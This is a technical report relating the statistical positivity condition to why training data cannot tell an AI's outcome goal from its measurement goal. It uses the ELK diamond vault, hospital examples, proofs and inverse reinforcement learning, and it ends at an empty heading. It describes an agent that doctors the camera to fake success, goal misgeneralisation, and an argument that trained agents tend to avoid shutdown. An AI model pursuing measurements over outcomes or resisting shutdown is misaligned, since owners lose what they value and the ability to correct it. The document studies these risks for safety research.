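# Positivity failure and the non-identifiability of outcome goals and measurement goals

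## Background: measurements, outcomes and the positivity condition

Designers of AI systems often cannot train a system directly on the fact they care about, so they train it on a measurement of that fact, such as a camera image or a human rater's verdict. If the measurement is right in every training case, a system that values the fact and a system that values the measurement can earn the same score on all the training data, and nobody can tell from those data which one the training has produced. The same kind of gap in the data occurs in medicine when some group of patients never receives the treatment being studied. Statisticians call the condition that rules out this gap positivity, or overlap. It requires every combination of circumstances and treatment needed for a comparison to occur with positive probability.

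### The vault, the diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI operates its many actuators. The owners cannot follow what the actuators do, so they judge each of the AI's plans by the camera image it leads to. That image can look the same whether the diamond is safe, a fake has replaced it, or somebody has tampered with the camera. A follow-up note, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, draws the same contrast between a diamond that stays in the vault and one that only appears to.

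Let $s$ stand for the complete state of this small world at the moment of judgement, camera included. The outcome $y(s)$ is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not. The measurement $m(s)$ is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it does not. That leaves four combinations:

| $y$ | $m$ | How it comes about | Value if $U(s)=y(s)$ | Value if $U(s)=m(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The diamond is safe and the camera works | 1 | 1 |
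| 0 | 0 | A thief has taken the diamond and the camera shows an empty pedestal | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | The diamond is safe but something blocks the lens | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | The diamond is gone, and a fake or a doctored picture hides the loss | 0 | 1 |

The bottom two rows are the discrepant cases, in which measurement and outcome differ. A blocked lens only frightens the owners, but a good fake is much worse because they lose the diamond without any warning.

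The obvious remedy is to add more cameras, some of them watching the others. Christiano and colleagues favour this but don't rely on it, because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan. In the table, extra cameras replace $m$ with a better $m$. Discrepant cases become rarer and harder to bring about, but the table still has four rows.

### Goals, and what data can settle about them

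The last two columns refer to utility functions. A utility function $U$ assigns a number to every state, and an agent with that function picks the action with the highest expected utility. An outcome goal is a utility function that depends on the state only through $y(s)$, the simplest being $U(s)=y(s)$. A measurement goal depends on the state only through $m(s)$. Many utility functions are neither, such as the product $U(s)=y(s)\,m(s)$, which assigns value only to states where the diamond is real and also shows on camera. This product agrees with both $y(s)$ and $m(s)$ in the top two rows.

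Training cases come from a probability distribution called the training distribution. Its support is the set of cases with positive probability, and the discrepancy rate, $\varepsilon$, is the probability that a training case is discrepant. When $\varepsilon = 0$, every case in the support is in the top two rows, where the two value columns are the same.

An estimator is any rule that takes a dataset and returns a guess at an unknown quantity. A training procedure is an estimator if the unknown quantity is the utility function the designer had in mind, since it takes in cases and produces a system that acts on some utility function. An estimator can guess wrong because the dataset is small, whereas identifiability concerns whether unlimited data would determine the quantity. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) restates the standard definition,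 which comes from Judea Pearl. A quantity $Q$ is identifiable within a class of models if any two models in the class that produce the same distribution of the observed variables also agree on $Q$.

Two models that produce the same distribution of the observed variables are observationally equivalent. To prove that $Q$ is not identifiable, it is enough to find two observationally equivalent models in which $Q$ differs. Even unlimited data could not distinguish them, because it would determine only the distribution they share. The proof for goals has this form, with an outcome goal and a measurement goal as the pair.

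Christiano and colleagues constructed such a pair for a related problem. They imagine giving the vault's AI a "reporter", an extra output trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. One possible reporter translates the AI's own picture of the situation into an answer. Another works out what a human would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If the humans who label the training cases never make a mistake, the two reporters give the same answers on the training set and so have the same loss (the error score that training reduces). Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce.

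### Treatment effects and the adjustment formula

Causal inference is the branch of statistics for estimating an action's effects from records of who happened to take it. *How do causal assumptions work?* (Labrecque, 2026) uses an invented example in which half of the hospitals in a dataset have adopted a prenatal program, Program A. The variable that the program might change is the death rate of newborns. Such a variable is usually called the outcome and written $Y$, but this report calls it the response, $R$, to distinguish it from $y(s)$. Hospitals with the program have 2.3 deaths per 1,000 births, and hospitals without it have 2.6.

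That difference of 0.3 compares two different groups of hospitals, whereas the program's effect compares the same hospitals with and without the program. Each hospital has two potential outcomes: $R^1$, the death rate it would have with the program, and $R^0$, the rate it would have without. The average effect is $E[R^1]-E[R^0]$, where $E$ is the average over all hospitals. No record contains both $R^1$ and $R^0$ for the same hospital, so inferring the effect from the records requires assumptions.

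The first is consistency. If $A$ records whether a hospital adopted the program (1 for yes, 0 for no), then a hospital with $A=a$ has $R=R^a$. This fails if the hospitals that nominally adopted Program A left out half of it, since their recorded death rate is then the rate under a different program. *Causal assumptions*, a chapter of Oxford lecture notes, gives another example. Losing the same amount of weight through a drug and through exercise may leave a patient with different risks of a heart attack, so "the effect of weight" is not yet well defined.

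Unconfoundedness is the second assumption (Labrecque's term for it is conditional exchangeability). Tertiary hospitals, the specialised ones that take referrals from the rest, tend to have better results and were also likelier to adopt the program, so the raw comparison mixes up the program with the type of hospital. Let $L$ be 1 for a tertiary hospital and 0 for any other. Unconfoundedness holds if, among hospitals of the same type, adoption has nothing to do with the potential outcomes:

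$$R^a \perp A \mid L \quad \text{for } a = 0, 1.$$

Positivity is the third. Within each type of hospital some must have adopted the program and some must not:

$$0 < \Pr(A=1 \mid L=l) < 1 \quad \text{for every } l \text{ with } \Pr(L=l)>0.$$

Labrecque lists a fourth assumption, that the records contain no measurement error, and shows how quickly errors can shrink an estimate. If ten hospitals of each kind are recorded in the wrong column, the difference falls from 0.3 to 0.18. If the records also misclassify 5% of newborn deaths in program hospitals, and 10% in the others, as stillbirths, it falls to 0.09. In the vault example with $\varepsilon=0$, the difficulty comes from the camera always being right in the training data, not from measurement error.

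With the three assumptions in hand, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, derive the standard formula for $E[R^a]$ in three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[R^a] &= \sum_l E[R^a \mid L=l]\,\Pr(L=l) && (1)\\
&= \sum_l E[R^a \mid A=a,\, L=l]\,\Pr(L=l) && (2)\\
&= \sum_l E[R \mid A=a,\, L=l]\,\Pr(L=l) && (3)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line (1) uses the law of total expectation, averaging within each stratum (the hospitals with the same value of $L$) and weighting the strata by their size. This step needs no assumption about who adopted the program. Line (3) follows from consistency, which lets us replace the potential outcome with the recorded response. Statisticians call line (3), which contains only observable quantities, the adjustment formula.

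Positivity does its work in line (2). Unconfoundedness allows the move from all the hospitals in a stratum to those that in fact took action $a$, provided that there are some. Written out, the new term is a ratio:

$$E[R^a \mid A=a, L=l] = \frac{E\big[R^a\,\mathbf{1}\{A=a\} \mid L=l\big]}{\Pr(A=a \mid L=l)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}$ is 1 for hospitals that took action $a$ and 0 for the rest. If no hospital in the stratum takes action $a$, this is zero divided by zero.

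The death rate those hospitals would have had is still a definite number, but the observed distribution puts no constraint on it. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a simple counter-example. A covariate $L$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the response is $L+A$, where $A$ is 1 with treatment and 0 without, and nobody in the observed data receives the treatment. A second rule, on which the response is $L$ without treatment and 0 with it, is wrong but fits the observed data perfectly. If everybody were treated, the true responses would be 1 and 2, while the second rule would give 0. *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time* (2026) calls a proposition that relies on a conditional probability "ill-posed" at any point outside the support, because any value for the probability there matches the same observed distribution.

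### One table, two treatment effects

Labrecque's hospitals show what this does to a real question. Suppose it turns out that no non-tertiary hospital adopted Program A. Split by type, the death rates per 1,000 births are these:

| Type of hospital | Share of all hospitals | Without Program A | With Program A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary | 75% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Non-tertiary | 25% | 2.9 | no data |

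(Labrecque does not give the shares. They follow from the earlier figures if all hospitals count equally. Half the hospitals adopted the program, all of them tertiary. The other half average 2.6, which is midway between 2.3 and 2.9, so half of that half must be non-tertiary.)

Among tertiary hospitals the program makes no difference. A regression that adjusts for hospital type would return an effect of zero, but as Labrecque points out, that zero applies only to tertiary hospitals. The regression fills in the empty cell under the assumption that the program has the same effect everywhere, so its result does not show that the original gap of 0.3 was due only to hospital type.

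Call the missing number $q$: the death rate that non-tertiary hospitals would have with the program. By direct calculation,

$$E[R^0] = 0.75 \times 2.3 + 0.25 \times 2.9 = 2.45, \qquad E[R^1] = 0.75 \times 2.3 + 0.25\,q,$$

so the average effect is $0.25\,(q-2.9)$. If $q=2.9$, the program does nothing anywhere. If $q=1.7$, it saves many newborns in the hospitals that never tried it, and the average effect is $-0.3$, which happens to be the raw difference that the stratified table seemed to have explained away. With $q=4.1$ the program is harmful, by the same amount.

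Each of these worlds meets the other assumptions. Consistency holds because every recorded rate is the potential outcome for the action the hospital took. Unconfoundedness also holds, trivially so among non-tertiary hospitals, where adoption cannot be related to anything because every hospital has $A=0$. The worlds differ only in what would have happened in non-tertiary hospitals under a program that none of them used, so they produce the same records and are observationally equivalent. Because the effect differs between them, it is not identifiable. Drawing more hospitals from the same distribution would not help, since the cell for non-tertiary adopters would stay empty.

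When $\varepsilon=0$, the training distribution assigns zero probability to the two rows of the vault's table in which the value columns differ, so these rows correspond to the empty cell.

### Structural and random violations

Labrecque gives two possible explanations for the empty cell. Perhaps only tertiary hospitals have the infrastructure to run the program. That would be a structural violation, because the gap is built into how the data arise. Or perhaps the dataset contains very few non-tertiary hospitals and by chance none of them had signed up. That would be a random violation, in which the combination could have occurred but is missing from a finite sample. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, cover both when they write of subgroups that "rarely or never" receive some treatments. The difference between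 "rarely" and "never" matters a great deal because, according to *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026), no statistical procedure can fix a structural violation, whereas a random one is more of an estimation issue, which techniques such as extrapolation may get around.

Medicine has many structural violations because doctors follow rules about whom to treat. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, notes that under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for thrombolysis, the drug treatment that dissolves clots. We can therefore learn almost nothing about thrombolysis in late arrivals from a registry of stroke patients, however large it grows. Zivich and colleagues also count penicillin for patients with a known penicillin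 allergy as a structural violation, even though hospital mistakes put the probability of treatment slightly above zero. This seems right, because a handful of accidental doses is a poor basis for an estimate, and few people want to know the average effect of giving penicillin to allergic patients.

Zivich and colleagues distinguish two positivity conditions. Deterministic positivity, which guards against structural violations, requires the true probability $\Pr(A=a\mid L=l)$ to be above zero. Stochastic positivity, which guards against random violations, requires the same of the observed proportion in a sample of $n$ units. If the true probability is zero, the observed proportion must be zero, but the observed proportion can be zero even when the true probability is not. Zivich and colleagues tie deterministic positivity to identifiability and stochastic positivity to estimability, meaning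 whether an estimator can recover the quantity from data.

Zivich and colleagues give a table of 246 people in four strata, one of which contains fifteen people, all treated. They then describe two populations that the sample could have come from. In one, people in that stratum cannot go untreated. In the other, each of them has a 1% chance of going untreated, and the researchers were "unlucky" to see no untreated person. But that result is likely even in the second population, where its probability is $0.99^{15}$, or about 86%. Only background knowledge about how the data arose can settle which population the sample came from. Similarly, a training log from the vault with no fake diamonds could come from a distribution with $\varepsilon=0$ or from one in which $\varepsilon$ is small but positive.

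For a random violation, the simplest remedy is more data, but this works only when the covariates take few values. If one of them is continuous, such as exact age, almost every stratum contains a single person, and no sample size will put people from both treatment groups in every stratum. The usual solution is a statistical model that uses data from neighbouring strata, which requires an assumption about how alike those strata are. Flexible machine-learning methods also need such an assumption, and it can enter through a setting that looks like a technicality. Zivich and colleagues consider fitting a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to their 246 people. If every final group in a tree must hold at least ten people, the forest's estimated probabilities are close to those of an ordinary logistic regression. If the minimum is five, the forest can estimate a probability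 of exactly zero in the problematic stratum, and the calculation of the effect then divides by zero.

None of this borrowing is justified when the violation is structural. The remaining options are to bound the answer or to change the question. The responses that Petersen and colleagues review all change the question, and they describe these as giving up some closeness to the original question in exchange for identifiability.

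### Positivity with a fixed margin

Positivity in the form given above excludes a probability of exactly zero and allows one in a billion. Many analyses need more. Strict positivity requires a fixed margin $\eta>0$ such that

$$\eta \le \Pr(A=1 \mid L=l) \le 1-\eta$$

in every stratum. *Causal assumptions* gives the reason: the margin is often necessary to keep the variance of an estimator under control. A common estimator weights each treated unit by one over its probability of treatment, so where that probability is 1%, each treated patient stands for a hundred.

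With finitely many strata, the two conditions nearly coincide, because the smallest positive probability is itself a margin, though it may be too small to be useful. They can differ when the covariate is continuous. Let $L$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the probability of treatment equal $L$. Positivity then holds with probability one, so the average effect is identifiable, but no fixed margin $\eta$ works, and the weights on treated units have infinite variance. An effect can therefore be identifiable even when weak overlap makes it hard to estimate precisely.

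Strict positivity is also harder to satisfy than it looks. To make unconfoundedness believable, researchers adjust for as many covariates as they can. But the more covariates there are, the better they predict who gets treated, and the closer the probabilities drift to 0 and 1. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, made the tension precise by deriving a bound on how far treated and untreated groups can differ, in their average covariates, if strict positivity holds. The bound tightens as the number of covariates grows. With very many covariates, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, the two groups must have nearly the same means, averaged over all the covariates, and in data that nobody randomised that is a lot to ask. (A randomised trial satisfies positivity by design.)

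"Strict positivity" has a different meaning for authors who work with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They use it to mean that every combination of values of all the observed variables has positive probability, with no margin required.

### Different formulas need different overlap

That graph-based condition is much stronger than the adjustment formula needs. Chen and Darwiche point out that it is enough for each treatment value to have positive probability within each stratum that occurs, however predictable the response is. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) credits Ilya Shpitser and Pearl with a similar relaxation for causal graphs in general, which requires only that the treatment have positive probability given its observed direct causes. It also shows that some such condition is necessary, because without one the rules of do-calculus,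 Pearl's system for turning statements about interventions into statements about observed data, are not sound.

A causal effect often has several correct formulas, which give the same answer when every combination of variable values occurs. When some combinations are missing, one formula can fail while another still works, as Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024) show in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*.

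Their simplest case has two covariates, either of which would be enough to adjust for. In a hospital version, suppose region influences which hospitals adopt Program A, and influences newborn deaths only through staffing levels. One of the three regions never adopts the program, so adjusting for region fails because that region has no hospitals with the program to compare with those without it. But every region has both well-staffed and badly staffed hospitals, so some hospital at each staffing level has adopted the program, and adjusting for staffing alone gives the right answer.

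A bigger change is to use a different kind of formula. Suppose Program A affects newborn deaths only by getting mothers an early scan, and that apart from the program nothing which affects the death rate also affects who gets scanned. Write $Z$ for the scan. The front-door formula then gives

$$E[R^a] = \sum_z \Pr(Z=z \mid A=a) \sum_{a'} E[R \mid A=a', Z=z]\,\Pr(A=a').$$

The type of hospital does not appear in it. The program and the scan now have to overlap, meaning that any scan status that occurs under action $a$ must occur among both adopters and non-adopters. Hwang and colleagues construct a distribution in which a confounder has three equally likely values, one of which excludes treatment. The adjustment formula fails for this distribution, but the front-door formula works. They also construct the reverse, in which treatment occurs in every stratum but some value of the intermediate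 variable never occurs under one of the actions.

In the hospital example, no non-tertiary hospital has adopted the program, but some patients at these hospitals get early scans anyway, and data on those patients can substitute for the missing data in the empty cell. This requires assuming that the program works only through scans, which the table cannot confirm. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025), which grew out of an attempt to separate the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia, applies the front-door formula inside the strata where positivity fails. It acknowledges that all of those strata must first be found, which is hard when there are many covariates.

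Which positivity condition is needed depends on the quantity being estimated. Estimating $E[R^1]$ alone requires adopters in every stratum, but not non-adopters. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* deals with studies of how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable. These studies need positivity for both the treatment and the intermediate variable, in a form that depends on the exact effect of interest.

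All these choices still require some positivity. Chen and Darwiche prove that if a treatment is an ancestor of the response in the causal graph, its effect is identifiable only if the assumptions guarantee that every value of the treatment has positive probability. The front-door formula can compensate for the lack of non-tertiary hospitals with Program A because other hospitals adopted it. If none had, the formula could not be used because $\Pr(Z=z\mid A=1)$ would be undefined.

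## Why no estimator can separate the two goals without discrepant cases

The vault fits the hospital table if we put the camera reading in the place of hospital type and the diamond in the place of Program A. Write $U(y,m)$ for the value a utility function assigns to a state with outcome $y$ and measurement $m$, supposing for now that nothing else about the state matters. The causal terms then translate as follows:

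| Term | Hospitals | Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One hospital | One occasion on which somebody labels a state |
| Treatment | Adopting Program A | Having the diamond in the vault, $y$ |
| Stratum | Hospitals of one type | States with the same camera reading, $m$ |
| Response | Newborn death rate | The label |
| Missing cells | Non-tertiary hospitals with the program | An empty vault that looks full, and a full vault that looks empty |
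| Estimand (the quantity to estimate) | Average effect of the program | $U(1,m)-U(0,m)$, the worth of the diamond at a given reading |

The estimand differs between the two goals. If $U=y$, the diamond is worth 1 at either reading, and if $U=m$ it is worth nothing at either. Positivity requires that the vault be sometimes full and sometimes empty at each reading:

$$0<\Pr(y=1\mid m)<1 \quad\text{for } m=0,1.$$

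When $\varepsilon=0$, these probabilities are 0 and 1, so positivity fails in both strata. The problem was less severe in the hospital example, where the tertiary hospitals still provided an answer for 75% of the total.

Positivity translates exactly. The average label for an empty vault that looks full is zero divided by zero, just like the death rate in the empty cell. Consistency is easier to satisfy than in medicine, because a utility function assigns a value to every state, so nobody has to imagine the same hospital under two different conditions. Unconfoundedness requires that whatever selects states for labelling does not also affect the labels in some other way.

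*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) makes a similar translation for the comparisons that developers use to train language models. The treatment is a whole item (a prompt with two candidate responses), the unit is the person who picks the better response, and the treatment's result is the pick. Unconfoundedness can easily fail here because medical experts, for example, may ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. Positivity means that every possible item has a positive probability of appearing. Given all three assumptions, the average pick that people would make on any item equals the average pick recorded for it. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar weaken positivity to overlap in the features that determine a text's value (latent overlap, the subject of a later section).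 Even this weaker condition fails if two features are perfectly correlated, as $y$ and $m$ are in the vault with $\varepsilon=0$, and then nobody can separate their effects.

The comparison with medicine is looser in other respects. The diamond normally causes the camera reading, so changing $y$ at a fixed $m$ requires a fake or a broken camera. The argument still holds, because the value of a state does not depend on how the state came about. A bigger difference is that nobody knows what death rate the non-tertiary hospitals would have had with the program, whereas the vault's owners know how they would label a fake if told it was one. However, they don't know the goal of the system they have trained.

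The trained system may also have no utility function in any useful sense. The proof below would still hold because it concerns only the labels, but applying its conclusion to a system's goal requires the system to have a utility function.

### The proof

Let an item $x$ be whatever gets a label, which is one state for a reward label and two states for a comparison. Items come from a distribution $p(x)$. Given an item, the label $\ell$ has the distribution $K(\ell \mid x, U(x))$, where $U(x)$ stands for the values that the utility function $U$ assigns to the state or states in $x$. The one substantive assumption is that the label depends on $U$ only through these values. Labels may be noisy, and some items may have noisier labels than others.

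Take two utility functions $U$ and $V$ that agree at every state in the support. For a dataset of $n$ items,

$$P_U(x_1,\ell_1,\dots,x_n,\ell_n)=\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i)\,K(\ell_i\mid x_i,U(x_i))=\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i)\,K(\ell_i\mid x_i,V(x_i))=P_V(x_1,\ell_1,\dots,x_n,\ell_n).$$

The middle equality is the only step to check. If some item has $p(x_i)=0$, both products are zero. If none does, all the states shown are in the support, so $U(x_i)=V(x_i)$ and the products match factor by factor. When $\varepsilon=0$, every state in the support has $y(s)=m(s)$, so the outcome goal $U=y$ and the measurement goal $V=m$ meet the condition. They are observationally equivalent, and the goal is not identifiable. (For continuous states, replace probabilities with densities and let $U$ and $V$ differ on a set of probability zero.)

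The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Here it is zero. Suppose a test takes in the data and announces one of the two goals, and let $q$ be the probability that it announces the measurement goal. Because the data have the same distribution either way, $q$ is the same whichever goal produced the labels. If the goals are equally likely beforehand, the test errs with probability

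$$\tfrac12\,q+\tfrac12\,(1-q)=\tfrac12,$$

which is no better than a coin toss. A Bayesian fares no better, since the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible dataset $D$:

$$\frac{\Pr(U=y\mid D)}{\Pr(U=m\mid D)}=\frac{\Pr(U=y)}{\Pr(U=m)}\times\frac{P_y(D)}{P_m(D)}=\frac{\Pr(U=y)}{\Pr(U=m)}.$$

Training procedures are subject to the same limit. Suppose a second group of designers, who make cameras and care about the picture itself, labels the same cases. Their labels have the same distribution as the vault owners'. If a procedure gives the owners a system with an outcome goal with probability $a$, it gives the camera makers such a system with the same probability, so they get the measurement goal they wanted with probability at most $1-a$, and the procedure cannot be reliable for both groups.

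Comparisons are no more informative than reward labels. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, sets the probability that a labeller prefers state $s$ to state $s'$ at $\sigma(U(s)-U(s'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If a labeller compares a full vault that looks full with an empty one that looks empty, the probability of preferring the full vault is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, under either goal. For two such full vaults, or two such empty ones, it is 50%. The goals predict different preferences only if the comparison includes a discrepant state. When a blocked lens is compared with a fake, the probability of preferring the blocked lens is 73% under an outcome goal and 27% under a measurement goal. With enough such comparisons, the difference in value could be estimated from the data, since Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that under their three assumptions it equals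 $\sigma^{-1}$ of the observed preference rate.

Letting the learner choose its own questions does not help if it can choose only among cases where the goals agree. *ExpEvolve* (2026) proves this for an agent that experiments in one environment and is then judged in another. If two hypotheses predict the same distribution of answers to every question the agent can ask, the next answer has the same distribution under both, whatever has happened so far. By induction, the whole transcript also has the same distribution under both, whatever the agent's budget. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for training on game levels where the true goal and a proxy call for different behaviour. It assumes that developers can train on such levels once they have found them, and says that other assumptions may be necessary if no such level is available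 before deployment.

Some kinds of information fall outside the proof. A labeller who writes "I would mark this down if the diamond were a fake" reveals a value at a state that nobody showed them, and an expert's planned behaviour can reveal the value of an option the expert avoided, as the next section explains. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that weaker ones may be enough with data from several environments. For direct labels, though, pooling environments helps only if at least one of them contains discrepant cases. If $\varepsilon=0$ in each environment, it is also zero in the pooled data, and the proof still applies.

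### Two identical columns

A regression makes the ambiguity concrete. Suppose the reward is linear in the outcome and the measurement,

$$r=\beta_y\,y+\beta_m\,m,$$

and the owners label 1,000 training cases, 900 with the diamond in the vault (reward 1) and 100 without it (reward 0). With $\varepsilon=0$, the column of $y$ values and the column of $m$ values are the same column. The least-squares equations are

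$$\begin{pmatrix}900&900\\900&900\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\beta_y\\ \beta_m\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}900\\900\end{pmatrix},$$

and both rows reduce to $\beta_y+\beta_m=1$. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity. The sum of the coefficients is identifiable and the split between them is not, because moving along the direction $(1,-1)$, which adds to one coefficient what it takes from the other, never changes a prediction on the training cases. A million cases in the same proportions would multiply every number in the matrix and on the right-hand side by 1,000 and leave the same equation. If the labels were noisy, more cases would pin down the sum ever more precisely and still not constrain the split.

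The identified set, meaning all the utility functions that fit the data distribution equally well, is larger than this line. Exact reward labels fix $U(1,1)=1$ and $U(0,0)=0$, and the values of the two discrepant states can be any numbers at all:

| Utility function | Value of a blocked lens, $U(1,0)$ | Value of a fake, $U(0,1)$ | Linear in $y$ and $m$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| $m$ | 0 | 1 | Yes |
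| $\tfrac12 y+\tfrac12 m$ | ½ | ½ | Yes |
| $3y-2m$ | 3 | −2 | Yes |
| $y\,m$ | 0 | 0 | No |
| $\max(y,m)$ | 1 | 1 | No |

The identified set is a plane, with one axis for each discrepant state. Requiring linearity reduces it to the line $U(1,0)+U(0,1)=1$. This excludes the goal of having a diamond that also shows on camera, but $y$ and $m$ are both on the line, so linearity can't separate them. If the data are comparisons instead of values, the set is slightly larger, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change the differences.

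### The same gap in learning from behaviour

Many systems learn from demonstrations instead of labels. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert who is pursuing it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows exactly which rewards cannot be told apart when the expert favours better actions without always taking the best one. Such an expert produces the same distribution of trajectories under rewards $r$ and $r+h$ if and only if $h$ is the sum of a potential-shaping term and a term that is zero outside a null set, which is a set of states and actions that occur with probability zero. This extends similar earlier results for finite environments to continuous ones.

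Potential shaping works like a deposit. Choose any function $\psi_t(s)$ of the time and state, with $\psi_{T+1}=0$ after the final step $T$, and replace the reward by

$$\tilde r_t(s,a)=r_t(s,a)+\psi_t(s)-E[\psi_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a].$$

The agent receives $\psi_t$ at each step and gives up the expected $\psi_{t+1}$. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel in expectation, except for $\psi_1$ at the starting state. The agent cannot influence $\psi_1$, so its optimal policy does not change.

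The null-set part of the theorem applies to the vault. Changing the reward from the outcome $y$ to the measurement $m$ means adding $h=m-y$, which is non-zero only in discrepant states. If those states have probability zero, then by the theorem the expert behaves the same way under both rewards.

The experts in this theorem take every available action with positive probability, so the environment, not the reward, determines which trajectories have probability zero. In a finite environment, a discrepant state then has probability zero only if no sequence of available actions leads to it, which is a structural violation of positivity.

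For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the directions behaviour cannot identify form the kernel of their loss function's Hessian matrix, the set of directions in which the loss is flat. In the regression above, the matrix of 900s has a kernel spanned by $(1,-1)$. Their main result, that the squared error of the estimated coefficients falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, assumes that the kernel contains only zero. Without that assumption, their analysis still applies to the combinations of coefficients that behaviour can identify. An estimator may therefore converge at the best possible rate on $\beta_y+\beta_m$ while the split between the two coefficients stays where it started.

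*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a counterpart of the identified set for trained agents, called the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state visited during training. This set is usually larger than the set consistent with reward labels, because only the agent's behaviour constrains it, and different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

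In the video game CoinRun, the training levels always have a coin at the end, so the training rewards fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. In experiments from 2022, agents trained on such levels ran to the end and ignored the coin when the experimenters put it elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation after correct feedback in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a related definition, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same optimal policies under every training distribution.

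*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much the ambiguity can affect test scores for models that answer questions about images and get their reward from an automatic checker. Suppose a new prompt asks for an answer format that no training prompt used. One policy follows the new instruction, and another gives the right answer in an old format. They behave identically on every other prompt, so both earn the maximum reward in training. If the new prompt makes up a share $w$ of the test and rewards range from $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$, their test scores differ by $w\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a share of 5%, the difference is 0.05.

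That result assumes the test distribution is the same for both policies, so a small $w$ is less reassuring when an agent can make plans that change how often discrepant cases occur. For example, an agent guarding the vault might have two plans. The first leaves the camera alone and keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.95. The second lets the diamond go and doctors the picture, so that the camera still shows the diamond with probability 0.99. An agent with the outcome goal compares 0.95 with 0 and chooses the first plan, while an agent with the measurement goal compares 0.95 with 0.99 and chooses the second. Discrepant cases never occur under the first plan but occur 99% of the time under the second, which always loses the diamond.

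### Inductive bias as a tie-breaker

One objection is that training has an inductive bias. A network starts from particular random weights, and its architecture and optimiser favour some functions over others. This bias will select one member of the identified set, perhaps the right one.

The solution that gets selected may have little to do with what anybody wants. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, and as the penalty shrinks towards zero it picks the smallest pair that fits, $\beta_y=\beta_m=\tfrac12$. A system with this utility function is indifferent between a blocked lens and a fake. Now suppose the software records a visible diamond as 10 instead of 1. The coefficients must satisfy $c_y+10\,c_m=1$, and the smallest solution is $c_y=1/101$, $c_m=10/101$. A blocked lens now has a utility of about 0.01 and a fake about 0.99. With the labels unchanged,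 the change of units has turned an even split between the two goals into something close to a pure measurement goal.

Simplicity is a better justified tie-breaker than the choice of units, but it can also favour the wrong rule. Tang and colleagues prove that if training picks the least complex of the policies with the highest training reward, any shortcut that is simpler than the correct rule and matches it in training will rank above it. They add that this does not show that real optimisers must find such shortcuts. Part of their proposition is also too general to be worrying on its own, since it covers any finite training set drawn from a continuous space, including those from which machine learning generalises well. The vault is harder because with $\varepsilon=0$ even an unlimited sample has no nearby discrepant cases to generalise from.

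Krakovna and Kramar use a different tie-breaker, a uniform random draw from the training-compatible goal set. In their example, an agent in a new situation can shut down or carry on. Suppose that carrying on would let it reach $n$ states that it can revisit indefinitely. Then, given a high enough discount factor (so that distant rewards count almost fully), at least $n$ compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours accepting it. With nine such states, at least 90% of the compatible goals that favour either option favour avoiding shutdown. The argument also needs non-negative rewards, a finite environment, and a new situation from which the agent can never return to any training state. The uniform draw is probably the weakest assumption. It is one more inductive bias, chosen because it is easy to analyse, and they list it among the assumptions they would like future work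 to relax.

In Bayesian terms, an inductive bias is a prior. Suppose an outcome goal and a measurement goal each start with a probability of 10%, and the other 80% belongs to goals that the labels will rule out, such as preferring an empty vault. After training, each of the two has a probability of 50%. The odds between them are still 1 to 1, though an observer could easily mistake the fivefold rise in the outcome goal's probability for evidence that the system values the diamond rather than the picture. If the odds had started at 99 to 1 in favor of the outcome goal, they would have stayed there, which may be good enough. But somebody would have to justify those starting odds with other evidence, such as the results of similar training runs where discrepant cases were available to check.

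Making the agent more capable does not solve the problem either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* discusses Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent that performs robustly well in an environment must have learned how causes and effects work there. Such an agent would presumably understand the difference between a diamond and a picture of one. But the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given, so it does not rule out an agent that knows the diamond is fake and still values the picture.

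### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

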